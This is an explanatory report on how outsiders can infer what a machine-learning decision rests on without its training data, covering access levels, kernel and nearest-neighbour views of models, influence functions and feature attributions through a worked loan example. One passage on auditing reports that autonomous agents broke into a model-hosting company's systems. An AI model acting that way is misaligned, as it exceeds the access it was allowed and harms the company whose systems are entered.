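# Inferring what a machine-learning decision rests on without access to its training data

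## The task: what is being asked and what the user can see

A machine-learning system produces predictions, decisions or text by applying patterns that a computer program has found in past cases, called training data. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots apply patterns found in writing. People who receive an output often want to know what it rests on. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence have developed many methods for finding out, some of which start from the training data. Few people outside the company that built a system ever see that data, so the practical problem is how much a person can work out without it.

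### A model and the cases behind it

A model is a formula that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, which are individual pieces of information such as an applicant's income or a patch of an X-ray image. Developers choose the formula's general shape, then run a program that adjusts the numbers in it until the outputs agree as well as possible with a collection of cases whose outcomes are already known. The collection is the training data, the recorded outcome of each case is its label, and the adjusted numbers are the model's weights. The result is a fitted rule that gives an output for every possible input, including inputs nobody has submitted yet. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (Lučić, 2022) describes this process as using information from the past to make predictions about unseen data.

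A very small loan model illustrates these terms. It has two features, income in units of 10,000 and debt payments in tenths of income, and was trained on data from five past borrowers.

| Case | Income | Debt payments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | defaulted |
| B | 3 | 4 | defaulted |
| C | 3 | 2 | repaid |
| D | 5 | 3 | repaid |
| E | 6 | 1 | repaid |
| Applicant | 3 | 3 | refused |

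The applicant earns 30,000 and pays 9,000 of it toward debts. Two past borrowers, B and C, had the same income. B paid 12,000 toward debts and defaulted on the loan, while C paid 6,000 and repaid it. The model scores the applicant by resemblance to all five past borrowers, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 0.5, as this applicant did. A reader of the table can check any guess about the refusal against rows A to E, but the applicant has never seen them.

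### Why outsiders rarely see the training data

Each row in a table like this one describes a person, so a lender that showed the rows to an applicant would reveal who had failed to repay. Lučić uses "confidentiality" to mean the protection of individuals in a training dataset, and distinguishes it from transparency, which concerns the model and how it came into use. A lender may well owe the applicant an explanation while also owing A and B confidentiality.

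Companies also treat the data as a commercial asset. A California law requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) to publish summaries of their training datasets. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that such datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A federal judge refused to block it for now (Brittain, *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The appeal court heard xAI in November 2026 and had not published a decision by the 28th.

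Having the training data would not by itself answer a question about one output, because the datasets can be too large for a person to read. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the company's datasets at trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A single trillion tokens of English is roughly 750 billion words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, more than 5,000 years to read.

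In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on five items about their training data: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether outsiders can get access to it, and whether they could reproduce it. Eight companies disclosed none of the five, and the average score was 15%. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one incentive not to disclose. But IBM scored on all five, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice.

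Disclosure laws give only limited help. California's does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The European Union requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content on a fixed template. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the level of detail varies by type of source, to protect trade secrets; for text collected from the web, large providers must list the top 10% of internet domains. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five such summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began that August, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September.

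Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that documents of this kind describe the data's contents vaguely and give almost no reasons for choosing it. A more basic problem for someone trying to understand one decision is that a list of sources does not connect any source to any output. Both laws also cover only generative or general-purpose models, so a lender's scoring model falls outside them.

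### Four meanings of "basis"

"What does this decision rest on?" is ambiguous. The applicant may want to know which parts of the input mattered, such as how far an income of 3 and debt payments of 3 each pulled the score down. A feature attribution answers this kind of question by giving each feature a number that measures how much it contributed to one output.

Someone checking the lender's conduct is more likely to want the general rule for how the score changes across all combinations of income and debt, and where approval turns into refusal. Lučić calls explanations of a single prediction local and explanations of a model's overall behavior global. The two can differ and both be correct, since a feature might matter little for this applicant but a great deal for people who earn more.

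The question can also be about past cases, such as whether the applicant would have got the loan if B had never borrowed. The technical term is influence, which means how much an output would change if the developer removed or reweighted one training case. Missing training data is a bigger problem for this meaning than for the others, because different sets of cases can produce the same rule. Many fitting methods would give exactly the same rule if there were ten borrowers, two identical to each of the five in the table, so someone who knew every possible applicant's score still could not tell how many people had defaulted.

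The user may instead be asking about the world, such as whether spending more of one's income on debt makes a borrower more likely to default. Perhaps B fell ill and the debts were incidental. The model has only two numbers and an outcome for each person, so its scores would be the same either way. Researchers call a feature a spurious signal when it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. To tell a spurious signal from a real one, a user needs to know about borrowers as well as the model.

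These meanings are easy to confuse. Suppose the lender truthfully tells the applicant that debt payments at 30% of income counted against the application. The applicant will probably assume that earlier borrowers with debt payments at that level failed to repay, but the only such borrower, D, repaid.

### Levels of access

What a user can find out depends on their access to the model. Writers on auditing usually distinguish white-box, grey-box and black-box access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) matches each to a typical holder. The model's owner has white-box access, which includes the weights and the training data. A firm that deploys another company's model has grey-box access, which includes its logs and settings but neither the weights nor the training data. An outside regulator has black-box access, which includes inputs, outputs and any behavior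 visible from outside.

People who lack the training data are more usefully grouped by how much they can test the model than by whether it is a black box. Someone who can submit a thousand inputs is far better placed to infer what a decision rests on than someone who has only a refusal letter, though the model is a black box to both.

| Access | What the user has | Methods it allows |
|---|---|---|
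| One output only | A decision on one case, perhaps with stated reasons | Checking the input for errors; comparing the stated reasons with the facts of the case |
| Query access | The ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, and nothing more | Changing features and watching the output; searching for a counterfactual explanation (a changed input, usually close to the original, that gets a different decision); estimating feature attributions; fitting a surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the answers |
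| Weight access | The model's fitted numbers | All of the above, plus calculating how sensitive the output is to each feature and examining the intermediate values inside the model |
| Weights of both the original and the further-trained model | Two sets of fitted numbers, from before and after additional training | All of the above, plus comparing the two sets to estimate what the additional training data contained |
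| Reference data of one's own | Cases that the user supplies because the training data is out of reach | Looking up similar cases with known outcomes; with query access, measuring average outputs for different groups; with weight access, testing whether the model responds to a concept for which the user has examples |

Reference data can accompany any of the other kinds of access, but it does not fully replace the training data. If the applicant finds an acquaintance with B's income and debts who defaulted, that acquaintance is like B but is not evidence that the lender's records contain any such person.

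The row with two sets of weights describes a common situation in which a company publishes a general model, and somebody trains it further on a narrower collection of text and releases the result without the collection. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used both sets of weights and a small labeled sample from the same source to estimate what share of the additional data each category made up. The average error was about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, two small and fairly old language models, compared with about 15 for guessing equal shares. The method does not identify individual cases.

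Researchers disagree about how much an outsider can learn about a model. Lučić finds it somewhat contradictory to treat a model as a black box in order to interpret it, but grants that auditors often have no alternative. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much outsiders can learn in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, and their results suggest that it depends on the question being asked.

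In one experiment, researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories), each with a known gap between its average outputs for two groups. They then trained a second network, the auditor, to estimate the gap. More queries, up to 100 per estimate, cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 as long as the auditor was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's inner layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is what one would expect, since the gap is calculated from the outputs, which are visible from outside.

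The result was quite different when the task was to catch a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditing network that saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Query-based methods rely on each answer belonging to the input submitted, and queries alone may not be enough to check that. The experiments used toy classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the effect sizes may not hold for a bank's or a hospital's system.

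### Three users

The refused applicant has one output and usually wants to decide whether to contest the refusal (some places give a legal right to reasons) or what to change before applying again. One output doesn't settle much of this, because a refusal at (3, 3) fits both a rule that rejects everyone earning under 40,000 and a rule that rejects everyone who spends more than a quarter of their income on debt. Paying off debts would be enough under the debt rule but wouldn't help under the income rule. One more case can help a lot. If a friend with the same income and debt payments of 2 got a loan from the same lender, the lender isn't using the income rule.

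A clinician whose hospital has bought a system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays wants to know whether a patient's positive result rests on the lungs or on something irrelevant, such as a label that the scanner prints in the corner. This is a question about parts of the input, and it leads to a question about facts in the world. The clinician may be able to submit altered images, if the vendor's contract allows it, and the hospital's archive of patients with confirmed diagnoses is good reference data. The clinician also knows what pneumonia looks like, which can't be learned from access to the model. The hospital probably cannot find out whether the vendor's training data included patients like this one.

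An outside auditor asks about the rule the lender's model follows, namely whether it scores one group lower than another across thousands of applicants. If the findings of Goyal and colleagues carry over, the auditor needs many queries and suitable reference data more than access to the weights. Auditors do not always have query access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers often have only black-box interaction with a deployed system, and that competition is making companies more restrictive about their data and models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that developers who grant more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

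Such terms can be narrow. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) that both OpenAI and Anthropic have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they were concerned that the findings could reveal trade secrets.

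## How a model's output depends on resemblance to past cases

The lender's model scores applicants by comparing them with all five past borrowers, which is simple enough to do by hand. The model belongs to one of the oldest families of prediction methods. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the *Book of Optics*, in which the 11th-century scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognize objects by sight.

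### A vote among past borrowers

The simplest version, k-nearest neighbors, finds the k past cases most similar to the new one and averages their outcomes. In this example, a repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as 0, and similarity is measured by the straight-line distance between two people's income and debt figures. With k = 3, the applicant's nearest neighbors are B, C and A. Only one of them repaid, so the score is 0.33 and the lender refuses. With k = 5, the score is 0.6 and the lender approves. Chen and Shah describe a trade-off between averaging over a few cases, which is noisy, and averaging over many, which includes people who are not much like the applicant.

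The lender's model avoids having to choose k. It counts everybody, but counts similar people more:

score(x) = Σ K(x, xᵢ)·yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the applicant, xᵢ is a past borrower, yᵢ is that borrower's outcome, and each sum runs over all five borrowers. K is a kernel, a function that returns a number for how similar two cases are. The lender uses K = exp(−d²), where d² is the squared difference in income plus the squared difference in debt payments. A borrower identical to the applicant has a K of 1, and K falls quickly toward 0 as d grows.

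| Case | d² | K | Outcome (yᵢ) | Score without this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.512 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.741 |
| C | 1 | 0.368 | 1 | 0.035 |
| D | 4 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.422 |
| E | 13 | about 0 | 1 | 0.434 |

The borrowers who repaid have a total K of 0.386, and all five together have 0.889, so the score is 0.386 / 0.889 = 0.434, which results in a refusal. B and C are equally similar to the applicant and had opposite outcomes, so they alone would give a score of 0.5. A's default lowers the score by more than D's repayment raises it.

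The last column measures influence. If the lender had never lent to A, the score would have been 0.512 and the applicant would have got the loan, even though A is less like the applicant than B or C is. B and C are equally similar to the applicant, but removing B raises the score by 0.306 and removing C lowers it by 0.399. In a vote like this one, removing a case with outcome y and a share w of the total K changes the score by w·(score − y)/(1 − w). For a given share, the change is therefore larger when the case's outcome is further from the current score, and C's outcome of 1 is further from 0.434 than B's outcome of 0.

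Duplicates can hide a record's influence. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that for many models, deleting one of two duplicates changes nothing, while deleting both changes a lot. If the lender's records held every borrower twice, deleting one copy of A would raise the score only to 0.470, still a refusal. Deleting both would give 0.512 again.

All of this depends on how the lender measures distance. Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, argues that default choices such as straight-line distance are typically not meaningful, because features differ in importance and interact with each other. For example, if the lender recorded income in units of 20,000 instead of 10,000, differences in income would count for less, and D would become as similar to the applicant as B and C. The same five borrowers would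 then produce a score of 0.530, and the model would approve the loan.

Models of this kind are unusual because they have no fitted numbers apart from the data. The lender has to keep the five records to score anyone, so handing over the model would mean handing over the records. Most models in use keep only their fitted numbers, but researchers have found ways to describe many of them as weighted votes too.

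### Rules that are also weighted sums

Suppose the lender had instead fitted a straight-line rule to the same five borrowers by ordinary linear regression, which minimizes the squared errors. The result is:

score = 1.08 + 0.08·income − 0.28·debt payments

The applicant scores 0.48 and is again refused. The three numbers in the rule came from the five past borrowers' outcomes, and the score can be rewritten algebraically as a weighted sum of those outcomes, with weights of 0.32 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.36 for C, 0.04 for D and 0.08 for E. This is true even though the rule looks nothing like a comparison with past borrowers and the lender could delete their records and keep using it. Statisticians call methods whose outputs are weighted sums of past outcomes smoothers. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, list nearest neighbors, kernel methods and "even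 linear regression" among them.

These weights do not match how closely each past borrower resembles the applicant. A has more weight than B, although B is more similar to the applicant, and E has twice the weight of D. For somebody with an income of 8 and no debts, A's weight is −0.52, so this person's score would have been lower if A had repaid the loan. A model can therefore be a weighted sum of past outcomes without giving more weight to similar cases.

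Support vector machines and other kernel machines keep the kernel but add learned weights. Their score is Σ aᵢ·K(x, xᵢ) + b, where training sets a number aᵢ for each past case and a constant b. The representer theorem, which *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) credits to Kimeldorf and Wahba (1971), explains why so many methods lead to this form. These methods search a very large space of functions built from a kernel for one that fits the training cases well, with a penalty on the function's size. Any component of the function that doesn't affect its values at the training cases adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so the best function has no such component. The best function is therefore a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training case.

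A support vector machine typically gives many past cases a weight aᵢ of exactly zero. Deleting one of these cases and retraining would not change the model, however closely the case resembled the applicant.

### Random forests and learned similarity

In a random forest, training determines which cases count as similar. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no tests on the features to sort cases into groups called leaves. It predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the new case's leaf. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each built with some randomness. Lin and Jeon showed in 2006 that this amounts to a nearest-neighbor method in which past cases that often share a leaf with the new case get more weight. Chen and Shah extend the argument to boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it.

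Suppose a forest for the loan data has two trees, each with one split. If the first tree can use only debt payments, the best split is at 3.5, because it separates the two defaulters from everybody else. The applicant lands in a leaf with C, D and E, all of whom repaid, so this tree's score is 1. If the second tree can use only income, the best split is at 4. The applicant lands in a leaf with A, B and C, of whom only C repaid, so this tree's score is one third. The forest's score is the average, 0.67, which is high enough to approve the loan.

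In this score, borrower C has a weight of one third and each of the others has one sixth. E therefore has as much weight as B, even though E is the borrower least like the applicant by the lender's distance measure. The first tree treats an applicant with debt payments of 3 as similar to E and different from B because, given the borrowers' outcomes, 3.5 was the useful place to split debt payments.

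*A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) gives a more general version of the result. If each leaf holds exactly one case and every tree uses all the data, the forest averages only over cases that have no other case inside the box between them and the query, however the program chooses the splits. For an actual forest, anyone who has the trees and the training data can calculate the weights directly. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) shows that suitably defined weights exactly reproduce a forest's predictions for its training cases, with each case scored only by trees that did not use it. *KESurv* (2026) builds on leaf-sharing weights to predict how long individual patients will survive.

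An exact list of the contributing cases may be too long to help a person much. In *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, Boström (2023) counted these cases for forests that predict a property of chemical compounds. With 3,500 training compounds and 100 trees, an average of 54 compounds contributed to each numerical prediction. When the forest predicted only whether the value was above or below average, 560 contributed, and in a similar test with 1,500 trees, more than 2,000 did. Boström proposes predicting from only the cases with the most weight, which substantially reduced the number of cases without hurting accuracy.

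A case's weight also doesn't measure how much the output would change if that case were removed from the training data. Curth and colleagues point out that a tree's weights depend on the training outcomes, so the standard formulas for the influence of one case don't carry over directly. Removing borrower A might change the questions in the tree, which could change every other borrower's weight.

### Neural networks as approximate kernel machines

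A neural network is a formula with many layers of simple calculations. Developers usually train it by gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the error on the training data. A step that corrects the network's error on borrower A also shifts other people's scores, including those of applicants the lender has not met. The size of the shift in an applicant's score depends on how much that score and A's respond to the same weights. The gradient of A's score, written ∇f(A), lists how much the score would change per unit change in each weight. Multiplying this list entry by entry with the applicant's gradient and adding up the results measures how much the two scores respond to the same weights.

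Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, adds up these shifts over the whole of training. If the steps are infinitely small, the final network is:

f(x) = b(x) + Σ aᵢ(x)·K(x, xᵢ), where K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ) dt

The term b(x) is the output before training, the integral runs over the course of training, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the error on case i pushed the output during training. Domingos calls K the path kernel and describes the network's weights as a superposition of the training examples. On this view, a network stores its past cases together in the same weights and compares a new input with all of them at once.

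The similarity a model relies on may be very different from what a person would recognize. For a linear model, the path kernel reduces to multiplying the two cases' values for each feature and adding the products. The applicant scores 24 with D, 21 with both B and E, 18 with A and 15 with C. C has the same income as the applicant and is one of the two nearest borrowers in the table, but it is the least similar of the five by this measure.

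Critics have questioned two conditions of the theorem. One is that training takes infinitely small steps. Domingos considers the resulting smooth path a good approximation in practice but leaves open how far the result extends. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that training with typical step sizes differs enough from this path to cause significant error. They derive a version that is exact for classifiers trained with the usual loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). It follows the new case's gradient continuously along each step while holding each training case's gradient at its value from the start of the step. The untrained network must also give the same output for every input, which developers can arrange by setting the last layer's weights to zero.

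The other problem is that aᵢ depends on x. Borrower A's weight varies with the applicant in Domingos's formula, as he notes in a remark after the proof, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is fixed. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence difficult to interpret and restate the result to say that, at each moment of training, the rate of change of the network's output is exactly a kernel machine. *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (2021) obtains fixed weights by assuming that the error on each training case pushes the output in the same direction throughout training. Bell and colleagues argue that this condition is not always sufficient.

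Even if the theorem holds, outsiders cannot use it to infer what a decision rests on, because calculating the path kernel requires every training case and the network's weights at every stage of training. A company that had kept only the finished model could not calculate it either.

Looking at the last layer alone is more practical. In most networks, the earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of that list. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) prove a representer theorem for this step. The theorem assumes that training penalized large weights in the last layer and ended at a point where small changes in the weights make no difference to the total error. Under these conditions, the score, before its conversion to a probability, is a sum over the training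 cases. Each case contributes the similarity between its representation and the new case's, multiplied by a number that depends on how much a small change in the training case's own score would still have changed its error when training ended.

Negative contributions can be informative. When one network mistook an antelope for a deer, the training images that counted most heavily against "antelope" showed antelopes with other animals and were labeled as the other animal. For a network trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to imitate the original outputs, which took under a minute for an image classifier and matched its outputs almost perfectly. However, the method doesn't account for how the training images also shaped the earlier layers, which produce the representation it uses. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists this reliance on the final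 layer as the method's main drawback.

In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) replace a language model's last layer with a simpler classifier. They run the training texts through the model, store the representations, and classify a new text by a vote among its nearest neighbors or by another simple method. They tested this with seven language models on two tasks, detecting toxic speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was largely comparable to the original networks'. Depending on the dataset, 12% to 27% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in favor of the replacement.

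This makes it possible to show a person exactly which past cases produced a decision. But Su and colleagues stress that the explanation applies to the replacement, not the original network, which may decide differently. An outsider therefore can't use the method to explain a lender's existing model. A lender willing to show applicants other people's records could adopt the replacement to make future decisions explainable.

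### Estimating influence without retraining

The direct way to find a training case's influence is to remove it and train again, which is easy with five borrowers and hopeless with billions of documents. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the answer from the finished model. If z is one of n training cases, the estimate is:

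change in f(x) on removing z ≈ (1/n)·∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L(z) is the model's loss on case z, and ∇L(z) is the direction in which the weights would move if z were removed from the training data. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from their fitted values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives how far the weights would move, which is further in directions that the other cases constrain only weakly. Multiplying by ∇f(x) converts this movement into a change in the output.

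For the straight-line loan rule, the formula predicts that removing A would raise the applicant's score from 0.480 to 0.518. Refitting the rule to the other four borrowers gives 0.558. The formula gets the direction of the change and the resulting decision right, but it predicts only about half the actual increase. It underestimates the increase because it assumes a small change to the training data, and removing A takes out one of only five borrowers.

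With large networks, the main obstacle is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight. Su and colleagues put the running time at np² + p³ for n cases and p weights. For a model with a billion weights, the second term alone is 10²⁷, so researchers use approximations of H. They can also study groups of cases. Brandsæter and Glad split the training data into subsets, retrain the model on different combinations of them, and average how much each subset changes a prediction.

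The formula requires the weights, the Hessian and the training case itself. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tested how much of this an outsider can do without. They trained a stand-in model on the same data and used it to calculate influences. This worked fairly well if the stand-in belonged to the same family of network designs as the target, even when the two differed in size. Stand-ins from a different family failed, including those trained to imitate the target's answers to queries. Even untrained networks gave somewhat informative results.

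Zhang and colleagues assume throughout that the outsider has the full training data. Without it, they say, the task is largely undefined because there are no cases to score. Someone with access to the model's weights could apply the formula to a borrower of their own, but that would only estimate the effect of adding that borrower to the training data.

### What influence studies find in language models

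For a language model, a training case is a passage of text and the output is usually the probability of a particular reply. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the formula to models with up to 52 billion weights by approximating H. The influence was spread over many passages, so the replies studied did not seem to come from reciting a handful of documents. In smaller models the influential passages often shared words with the reply, while in the largest they tended to share its theme, sometimes in another language.

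However, a passage had almost no influence if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order to the query and reply. People would consider "the first president was Washington" and "Washington was the first president" to be the same fact, but these models apparently did not treat them as the same kind of case.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) calculated how 2.5 billion tokens of training text influenced two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. They tended to show how to solve that type of problem, for example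 with a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents were often influential for other problems of the same type.

"The model has seen something like this before" can mean that its training text contained the answer or the method for reaching it. Both studies rely on approximate formulas and examine only part of the training text, so they could easily miss a document that mattered.

Another approach is to compare a model's behavior with what different theories predict. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested whether the language model GPT-J preferred "-ity" or "-ness" for turning each made-up adjective into a noun. They fitted two simpler models to the words in GPT-J's public training text. One learned general rules, and the other compared each new adjective with stored words.

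For types of adjective that nearly always take the same ending, a simpler model that applies general rules and one that compares words with stored ones predicted GPT-J's choices equally well. For types that vary, the comparison model did much better. GPT-J's choices also depended on how often individual words appeared in the training text, even for the regular types, and a general rule would not produce that pattern. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-J relies on resemblance to past cases in one area of grammar. GPT-J is small and dates from 2021, so current models may behave differently.

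### Do models only match past cases?

Results like these, especially Domingos's theorem, can suggest that a model only matches new inputs to old ones. Domingos comes close to this view, since he doubts that deep networks discover new ways of representing data. On this account, training only selects from features the network's design already provides.

The claim may apply to too many models. Even the straight-line loan rule, about as simple as a rule can be, is a weighted sum of past outcomes. If that counts as matching, calling a model a matcher barely helps predict how it will treat the next applicant.

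The claim also leaves out where the similarity measure comes from. The lender chose the distance in the original loan model, but the forest learned its own from the outcomes. A network's path kernel depends on the path its weights took during training, which the training data shaped. Much of what such a model has learned is in the measure, which determines which differences matter. Someone who looks for similar past cases by eye uses a different measure and may pick cases that had little influence on the output.

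Past cases can also bear on a new one through their differences. Hüllermeier gives the example of a manager who wants to know why an academic journal was rated B and not A. Pointing to a similar journal with a B is not very convincing. It may be more persuasive to compare the manager's journal with an A journal, and then show another B journal and A journal that differ in the same way. If the only difference in each pair is 100 articles a year, the manager learns that the rating depends on the number of articles.

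Some networks learn procedures that are hard to call matching. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. Copying the answer from the nearest known sum fails because changing either number by one changes the answer. Some of the networks instead placed each number at an angle on a circle and combined the angles, which gives correct answers for sums that were not in the training data. Others learned a different procedure that also worked.

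Courtois and colleagues, however, found that networks mastered simple tasks completely but failed on a harder one, recovering a shape from its outline, when the examples were too different from the training set, as the kernel account would predict. The extent of matching seems to vary with the task, so knowing that a model is a neural network does not establish how much a particular output depends on it.

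Finding a similar borrower who defaulted would therefore not explain why the applicant was refused, even if the lender opened its records. The applicant would still need to know what the model treats as similar. Anyone with query access can study this without the records by observing how the model's scores change between inputs, since its measure of similarity affects those changes.

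## Crediting the decision to parts of the input

The refused applicant scored 0.434, needed 0.5, and may want to know how much of the low score comes from income and how much from debt payments. Many feature attribution methods can be used to work this out with only query access, but most of them compare the input with other cases, which the standard software takes from the training data.

### Shapley values

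The best-known method uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Imagine starting with no features, adding them one at a time, and noting how much the output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so the formula averages over every possible order:

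φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present.

A model can't leave features out. The lender's formula returns nothing when given an income but no debt figure. The usual solution is to keep the applicant's values for the features in S, take the rest from each case z in a set of other cases, called the background set, and average the outputs. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) stress in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that the result explains a prediction only in contrast to those background cases.

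Suppose borrower E, with an income of 6 and debt payments of 1, is the only background case. The calculation needs four scores.

| | Debt payments of 1 (E's) | Debt payments of 3 (applicant's) |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 6 (E's) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Income of 3 (applicant's) | 1.000 | 0.434 |

If we start from E's figures and switch to the applicant's income first, the score barely changes, and switching the debt payments next causes the whole drop. In the other order, income causes the whole drop. Averaged over both orders, each feature contributes −0.283, and the two contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and E's. Researchers call this property completeness.

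The number of sets S grows quickly with the number of features, and a model with 20 features has more than 500,000 of them for each feature. SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, therefore usually works with a sample of the sets and a sample of background cases. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used up to 1,024 sets and 100 background cases, or roughly 100,000 queries per person for a model with ten features. A lender can run that many queries more easily than an outsider who has to submit each one through a website. A much faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees, but it requires the trees themselves.

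### Gradients and baselines

Another measure of a feature's importance is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it as an explanation of single decisions. For the applicant, the gradient is +0.179 per extra 10,000 of income and −0.959 per extra tenth of income spent on debt. Someone with access to the weights can calculate the gradient exactly, while someone with query access can estimate it by slightly changing each feature and comparing scores.

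Gradients need no background set, but they describe only the effect of small changes. E has a score of 1.000 and a gradient of almost zero for both features, although someone with a much lower income and higher debts would be refused. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this problem, called saturation, with the function 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 1 is only 0.034.

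Integrated Gradients addresses saturation by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a chosen starting point x′, the baseline, to the input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Integrated Gradients is also complete, so its values add up to the difference in scores. With E as the baseline, income gets about −0.16 and debt payments about −0.41, whereas the Shapley values were equal. Neither pair has sampling error. They differ because the Shapley formula uses only the four combinations in the table, while Integrated Gradients depends on how the score changes along the line. Most of the fall happens near the applicant's end, where the score is more sensitive to debt.

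Choosing a baseline is difficult for images. Many programs use an all-black picture, but the formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel gets zero credit even if the model relies on it. This could mislead the clinician with the pneumonia detector, because air-filled lung looks dark on an X-ray. Sarpong and Commey consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image, though an average image again requires a collection of images.

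### Surrogate models

LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple surrogate model g near one input x. It creates altered copies of x, queries the original model f on each, and fits g to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to x. Formally, it looks for the g that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where πₓ is the weighting by closeness to x, L measures how badly g imitates f under that weighting, and Ω penalizes complexity.

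A version of this takes five queries on the loan model. The applicant scores 0.434. Lowering income by 1 gives 0.212, and raising it by 1 gives 0.780. Lowering debt payments by 1 gives 0.976, and raising them by 1 gives 0.018. The best linear fit to these five scores has a slope of +0.284 for income and −0.479 for debt payments. The slope for debt is half the gradient because steps this large reach the regions on both sides of the applicant where the score levels off.

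The result therefore depends on how far the altered copies are from the original. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, point out that the original LIME uses the training data to set this distance for tables of numbers. They offer a version that works without the data and varies each number randomly with a standard deviation of 1% of its value. The applicant's income would then change by about 300, and only about one altered copy in a hundred would get a different decision. When nearly all the copies get the same decision, the program changes more features at once and draws more copies.

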